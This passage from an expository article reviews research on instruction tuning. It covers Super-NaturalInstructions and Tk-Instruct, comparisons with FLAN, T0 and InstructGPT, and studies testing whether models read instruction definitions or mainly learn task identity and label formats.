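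One or two other contributors reviewed each task, usually over four to six rounds. Crowdworkers then commented on the English instructions. Wang and colleagues simplified the schema to a definition and positive and negative examples, each with a short explanation.

For its English test, Super-NaturalInstructions held out whole categories of tasks, 119 tasks in all. It also removed any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 tasks for training. These steps ruled out most of the near copies that made the random split of Natural Instructions easy. Tk-Instruct is T5 fine-tuned on the training tasks. Every model received the same input: the definition, two positive examples and the instance.

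| Method | Parameters | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | none | 14.2 |
| Copying the output of an example | none | 28.5 |
| T5 without instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks | 11 billion | 74.3 |

Tk-Instruct closes about 70% of the gap between untuned T5 and a T5 model trained on the test tasks themselves. This is strong evidence that the training carries over to new categories of task, because all three models have the same architecture and size. The ten-point lead over InstructGPT is harder to interpret. Tk-Instruct, unlike InstructGPT, had trained on hundreds of tasks in exactly the format of the test. But InstructGPT may have trained on some of the test tasks, which couldn't be ruled out because OpenAI had not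 released its data.

Crowdworkers judged Tk-Instruct's answer at least as good as the reference answer 77% of the time. Across the models tested, these human ratings rose almost exactly in line with ROUGE-L, which supports the table's ranking of the models. But Wang and colleagues warn that copying the input can earn a high ROUGE-L score on tasks such as correcting grammar.

On 35 non-English tasks, a multilingual version of Tk-Instruct scored 66.1 and InstructGPT scored 52.8. These results are less impressive than they look, because a model trained on the tasks scored 94.0. InstructGPT also barely beat copying the output of an example, which ignores the input and scored 50.3.

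### Why T0 did badly

On Super-NaturalInstructions, T0 scored only two points more than untuned T5, although it had beaten GPT-3 on most of the datasets in its own paper. Wang and colleagues suspect that the style of the instructions caused the low score. T0 had trained on short prompts without examples, but this test gave it a definition of about 57 words followed by two solved examples. The T0 paper had tested it on new tasks, but only with prompts in the style it had trained on.

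The scoring may also have contributed. T0's earlier results came from ranking a fixed set of options, while this test required it to write the answer. Wang and colleagues regard free text as the more realistic test, because someone with a new task may not have a list of possible answers. T0's success at unseen tasks in the earlier format did not carry over to this one, but they didn't test it on the same tasks with option ranking, so we can't tell how much of the low score came from the scoring and how much from the style.

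### More tasks or more data?

With 1,616 tasks, Wang and colleagues could also test what makes this kind of training work. They trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 on different numbers of tasks, and the score grew with the logarithm of that number, so each doubling added roughly the same number of points. Mishra and colleagues had found a similar rise with a few dozen tasks, while FLAN had improved with more task clusters and T0 with more datasets.

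Adding instances of the same tasks helped much less. The score levelled off at about 64 instances per task, or roughly 48,000 across the 757 tasks. The full dataset has about five million. A fixed budget is therefore better spent on collecting many small tasks than a few large ones.

More tasks could also partly make up for a smaller model. A 770-million-parameter T5 trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks (48.4). The experiment doesn't show why extra tasks help. Extra tasks expose the model to more kinds of instruction, but they also make it more likely that some training task resembles a test task.

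### Later use of the data

Super-NaturalInstructions supplied 1,554 of the 1,836 tasks that Chung and colleagues used to train Flan-T5. In January 2023, Longpre, Hou and colleagues described the public version of that mixture in *The Flan Collection*. The collection combines further sources with the data from FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions, three projects that had started with different ideas of what an instruction should look like.

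*Self-Instruct* (December 2022), by Yizhong Wang, Kordi and colleagues, also used the 119 English test tasks. They had GPT-3 write tens of thousands of new instructions with answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This raised its score on the 119 tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 when the input contained only the definition. Untuned GPT-3 had scored 45.0 on the same tasks when the input also contained two solved examples.

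## Whether the models follow the instructions or only recognise the task

On the random split of Natural Instructions, BART scored 13 without instructions and 32 with them. But the model without instructions had no way to tell which task it was doing, so any hint about the task should raise its score. The gain therefore shows that information about the task helps, but not that the model uses the details of the instructions.

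The problem is clearest in classification. BART scored 0 on these tasks without instructions, 7 with the one-line prompt, and 50 with both the prompt and the definition. A definition of a classification task usually names the permitted labels. In the DROP task that sorts answers into spans, numbers and dates, a model that learned only those three words and chose among them at random would score about 33. With two labels, it would score 50. BART may therefore have learned from the definition what each label means, or only which words it was allowed to write.

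Mishra and colleagues offer some evidence that the models follow the instructions. They asked human annotators which fields of the instructions were helpful, and the answers largely matched the fields that helped BART. For classification the annotators named only the definition, and for small changes to a text they named the things to avoid. But this match is weak evidence, because a person also needs the definition to learn the labels.

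### A name in place of an instruction

One way to tell whether a model follows instructions or only recognises the task is to identify the task without describing it. Wei and colleagues did this with FLAN, to check whether its gains came only from training on many tasks. They trained one version of the model on bare inputs and outputs, and another on inputs that began with the name of the task and dataset, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". They tested both on four held-out task clusters.

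| Training input | Test input | Inference | Reading | Questions from memory | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| No instructions | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Name | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Name | Name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

The 18-point gap between the first two rows probably overstates the value of instructions, because the second model was trained without them but tested with them. The last row is a fairer comparison, since that model was trained and tested on the same kind of input. That input identified the task, yet the model still scored eight points lower than FLAN.

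Natural language inference is the exception. There, the name-only model scored four points higher than FLAN. Wei and colleagues attribute this largely to CB, a dataset with only 56 test examples, on which the name-only model scored 83.9 and FLAN averaged 64.1. Without CB, both models score about 54.

So FLAN gained more from an instruction than from a name, but it is less clear why. FLAN's instructions average eight words and contain little detail, so part of the benefit may come from putting the request in an ordinary sentence, which is closer to the model's pre-training text.

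Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with longer instructions, using a 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct. The model scored 21.2 when trained and tested with a short label made of the dataset's name and the task's category, and 45.0 with a definition instead. The gap is much wider than FLAN's, but this test requires the model to write its answer, and the label doesn't list the permitted answers. The model scored 49.3 with two solved examples and no definition, and 54.3 with both.

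The researchers also tested each model on kinds of instruction it had not trained with. Models trained only on definitions scored 31 to 38 when given only examples, while models trained on examples scored 44 to 50. Models trained only on examples scored lower still, 22 to 24, when given only a definition. The model trained on bare labels scored 33 with definitions, though it had never trained on them either, so training on examples alone may have taught the other models to disregard definitions.

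A model trained on a definition and two examples could still use the definition alone, scoring 42.1, or the examples alone, scoring 49.0. In these experiments, learning to follow instructions partly meant learning to use a particular kind of input.

### Prompts that ask for something else

If a model follows its instructions, a wrong instruction should lead it astray. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this on natural language inference (whether a second sentence follows from a first), mainly with a dataset called RTE. They wrote more than 30 templates of several kinds:

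- instructive, such as "Are we justified in saying that" before the second sentence;
- misleading, such as a question about whether the text is sports news;
- irrelevant, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes;
- null, with the two sentences and nothing else.

They gave each model between 0 and 256 solved examples. Most of the models trained on these examples, while GPT-3 received them in its prompt. With examples available, every model learned just as fast from irrelevant templates as from instructive ones. Null templates were generally far worse. These results matter less for unseen tasks than they may seem to, because a model can work out the task from solved examples and needs the instruction less.

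The results without examples are harder to dismiss. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with misleading templates as with instructive ones. T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, was the only model to do significantly better with instructive templates than with every other kind. Yet even T0++ scored the same 78% with a proper instruction and with a template that asked whether the text was grammatical. All the sentences are grammatical, so a model that answered that question would always have said yes and scored 52.7%, which means T0++ was evidently still doing the inference task.

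The choice of answer words made much more difference. For ALBERT, a small model trained on 32 examples, swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" cut the median accuracy by 22 points. T0 learned faster from a misleading template with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper one with "cat" and "dog".

Webson and Pavlick reject the idea that the models ignored their prompts altogether, since the kind of template would then have made no difference. Two sentences followed by a yes-or-no question may have been enough to suggest an inference task, whatever the question was, which would fit their results. Their other datasets gave similar results, but most of those also tested inference.

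The paper states that its findings contradict the claim in Natural Instructions that models benefit from elaborate instructions. It then narrows the disagreement by noting that GPT-3 gained mostly from the examples in those instructions and only mildly from the definitions. That is true of GPT-3, but BART's average score rose from 20 to 30 when the definition was added to the prompt. BART had been trained on definitions and had to distinguish many tasks, so the definitions were more useful to it.

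People who had built these datasets and models also raised doubts. Webson and Pavlick list *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), whose first author is Khashabi, among the papers that question how much models need meaningful instructions. Webson was also a lead author of the T0 paper. Webson and colleagues write there that the leading hypothesis is that models learn to understand prompts as instructions, but they "remain agnostic as to why prompts support generalization". They claim only that prompts are a natural format for training on many tasks and that the training works.

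### Guessing among the right labels

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested the objection on Super-NaturalInstructions. They reduced the definitions of classification tasks to a list of labels, deleted the definitions of all other tasks, and kept two solved examples in the input. A 770-million-parameter T5 trained and tested on these shortened inputs did almost as well as one trained and tested with the full definitions.

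Picking a permitted label at random gives the right answer 42.6% of the time on the classification tasks. T5 was right 13% of the time before instruction tuning and 43% after training on a single instance of each task. Over the same step, the share of its answers that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%. All of this 30-point gain could therefore come from learning to answer with a permitted label. Training on 200 instances per task raised accuracy to 52%, nine points better than guessing.

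In another experiment, the examples in the training instructions had the right form but wrong answers. With up to 50 training instances per task, the wrong answers made almost no difference to scores on unseen tasks, and with 200 the models trained on correct examples scored only slightly higher. But wrong examples at test time lowered the scores of every model, including those trained on wrong ones. So the models used the content of the examples, and they can't have learned to do so from examples with wrong answers. Kung and Peng acknowledge that pre-trained models may already understand instructions to some degree, which their experiments did not examine. If so, instruction tuning may mainly teach the form of an answer, while the model applies what it already knew.

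The same paper helps explain T0's low score on Super-NaturalInstructions. Only 65% of T0's answers to classification tasks were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to those labels, its accuracy rose from 34% to 51%. T0 thus overtook a 770-million-parameter Tk-Instruct trained on ten instances per task, which rose only from 44% to 47%. The restriction also cut Tk-Instruct's overall lead from 13 ROUGE-L points to five. Much of T0's low score therefore came from the form of its answers, although it still trailed by 15 points on tasks that call for free text.

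### Which parts of a definition matter

Kung and Peng removed all or nearly all of each definition. In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) marked whether each sentence or part of a sentence in the Super-NaturalInstructions definitions described the input, the action, the output or the labels. They then deleted one kind of content at a time and retrained the model. The scores below are for a 3-billion-parameter T5 on 76 tasks kept out of the training set. The input always included two solved examples.

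| Definition | Classification | Free text | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 70.8 | 41.2 | 53.6 |
| None | 55.6 | 36.0 | 44.3 |
| Words in random order | 64.1 | 37.3 | 48.6 |
| Without label information | 55.3 | 35.5 | 43.9 |
| Without description of the input | 64.9 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Without secondary details | 66.7 | 40.6 | 52.2 |
| Only category, domain, type of reasoning and labels | 73.4 | 39.2 | 53.2 |

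Choosing a label at random scores 53.4 on the classification tasks. Given the rest of the definition but no label information, the model scored only two points higher. A definition with its words shuffled still gave almost half the benefit of the intact one, so much of the benefit did not depend on word order.

The label information itself has two parts, the list of labels and the explanation of what each one means. Yin and colleagues removed them separately and found that the effect depended on whether the labels had appeared in training:

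| Labels | Change without the list | Change without the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | +0.1 | −13.2 |
| Not seen in training | −15.9 | −6.1 |

The top row is the best evidence in these studies that a model uses the meaning of a definition. The model had already learned labels like "yes" and "no", and its score did not drop when the list of labels was removed. Removing the explanations of the labels lowered its score by 13 points, which shows that it was using the definition for more than the permitted words. Yin and colleagues suggest that the explanations help the model distinguish the meanings that one label has in different tasks.

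The last row of the earlier table complicates this. In that row, a form that lists the labels without explaining them, along with facts such as the task's category, replaces the definition, and the model does about as well. A category name can apparently show what "yes" means in a task as well as an explanation can. The model would then be recognising the task more than reading the instruction. However, the category names may have been familiar to the model, since the 76 tasks came from the original training set. In Wang and colleagues' test, where the category was new to the model, the bare label was nearly useless.

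Yin and colleagues also shortened definitions automatically. Their program removed phrases one at a time, as long as the trained model's score on 100 labelled examples did not fall. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this left 41% of the text, and the average score on fresh examples of the same tasks rose from 50.3 to 53.1. The program kept 80% of the label explanations but only about a third of the descriptions of the input. It used correct answers to the test task to choose what to remove, so some of the improvement comes from fitting the wording to that task. Without such answers, someone writing an instruction for a new task would not know which phrases to remove.

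A model that can still do a task after some of the text is deleted would not necessarily have ignored that text. A person given two solved examples and a list of labels could often do without the definition too, and Kung and Peng themselves cite an earlier finding that both people and models can guess a task from a few examples. Misleading prompts are better evidence of whether a model ignores instructions, because a person who read them would answer differently.

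### Wording that passes from the instructions to the answers

Instructions can also raise a model's score through their wording, without making the model better at the task. MC-TACO's workers copied the phrase "how long" from the instruction examples, so a model that imitates the same examples can match the reference answers.

Parmar and colleagues found similar copying in datasets other than MC-TACO. On average across their 14 datasets, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one word pattern, and the same pattern appeared in about 60% of the data that workers produced. Sometimes workers used the pattern more often than the instruction examples did. In Quoref, questions that ask for a name, such as "What is the name", make up 36% of the instruction examples and nearly 60% of the data.

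They also measured how the repetition affects models. A model trained only on DROP questions that followed the pattern, such as "How many yards", scored 76 on test questions that also followed it and 32 on the rest. Training on all of the DROP data removed that gap. Across seven datasets, smaller models trained on all the data still scored slightly higher on questions that followed the pattern (56, against 52 on the rest), and for larger models the difference was about one point. The bias therefore inflates ordinary test scores, though usually only slightly.

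The effect may be larger in Natural Instructions because the examples, or edited versions of them, also appear in the model's input. Mishra and colleagues present it as an advantage that their instructions were written before the data and so had to define each task completely, whereas the contributors to FLAN and T0 wrote theirs afterwards. But writing the instructions first also allows their wording to carry over into the data.

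This weakens the evidence from question writing, where positive examples raised BART's score most. It doesn't explain the gain in classification, which came from the definition, not the examples. A fairer test of question writing would use reference questions written by people who had never seen the instruction's examples.

### Larger models and more varied instructions

All of these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and apart from FLAN and GPT-3, none of the models had more than 11 billion parameters. The results can't settle whether the much larger models of 2026 follow instructions or only recognise the task, though there are some signs that this depends on a model's size and training.

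Yin and colleagues found that adding the full definition to two solved examples raised scores by 1.5 points for a 400-million-parameter BART model, 4.0 for the 770-million-parameter T5 and 9.4 for the 3-billion-parameter T5. Removing the secondary details barely lowered the scores of the two smaller models but lowered the largest model's by 1.5 points. The larger models benefited more from the same text, which may be why Kung and Peng, whose main experiments used the 770-million-parameter T5, found that definitions hardly mattered.

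The trend is uneven. Kung and Peng also trained LLaMA, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, on Super-NaturalInstructions. With the cut-down definitions, it lost only about three points on both classification and free text.

Alpaca, a version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 varied instructions instead of a fixed set of tasks, behaved differently. Without any training on Super-NaturalInstructions, it scored 44.4 on the free-text tasks with full definitions and 34.8 without definitions. On classification tasks, where it still had the list of labels, it lost only 3.4 points. Training it on the dataset, with full or cut-down definitions, reduced its loss on free text from 9.6 points to three.

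The two comparisons differ slightly, because in the second one Alpaca could get used to the missing definitions during training. But a plausible reason for the difference in results is that Super-NaturalInstructions repeats the same definition with every instance of a task, so a model can learn to treat the definition as a long name for the task. That shortcut is of little use with 52,000 different instructions, and the model has to work out the task from the text.
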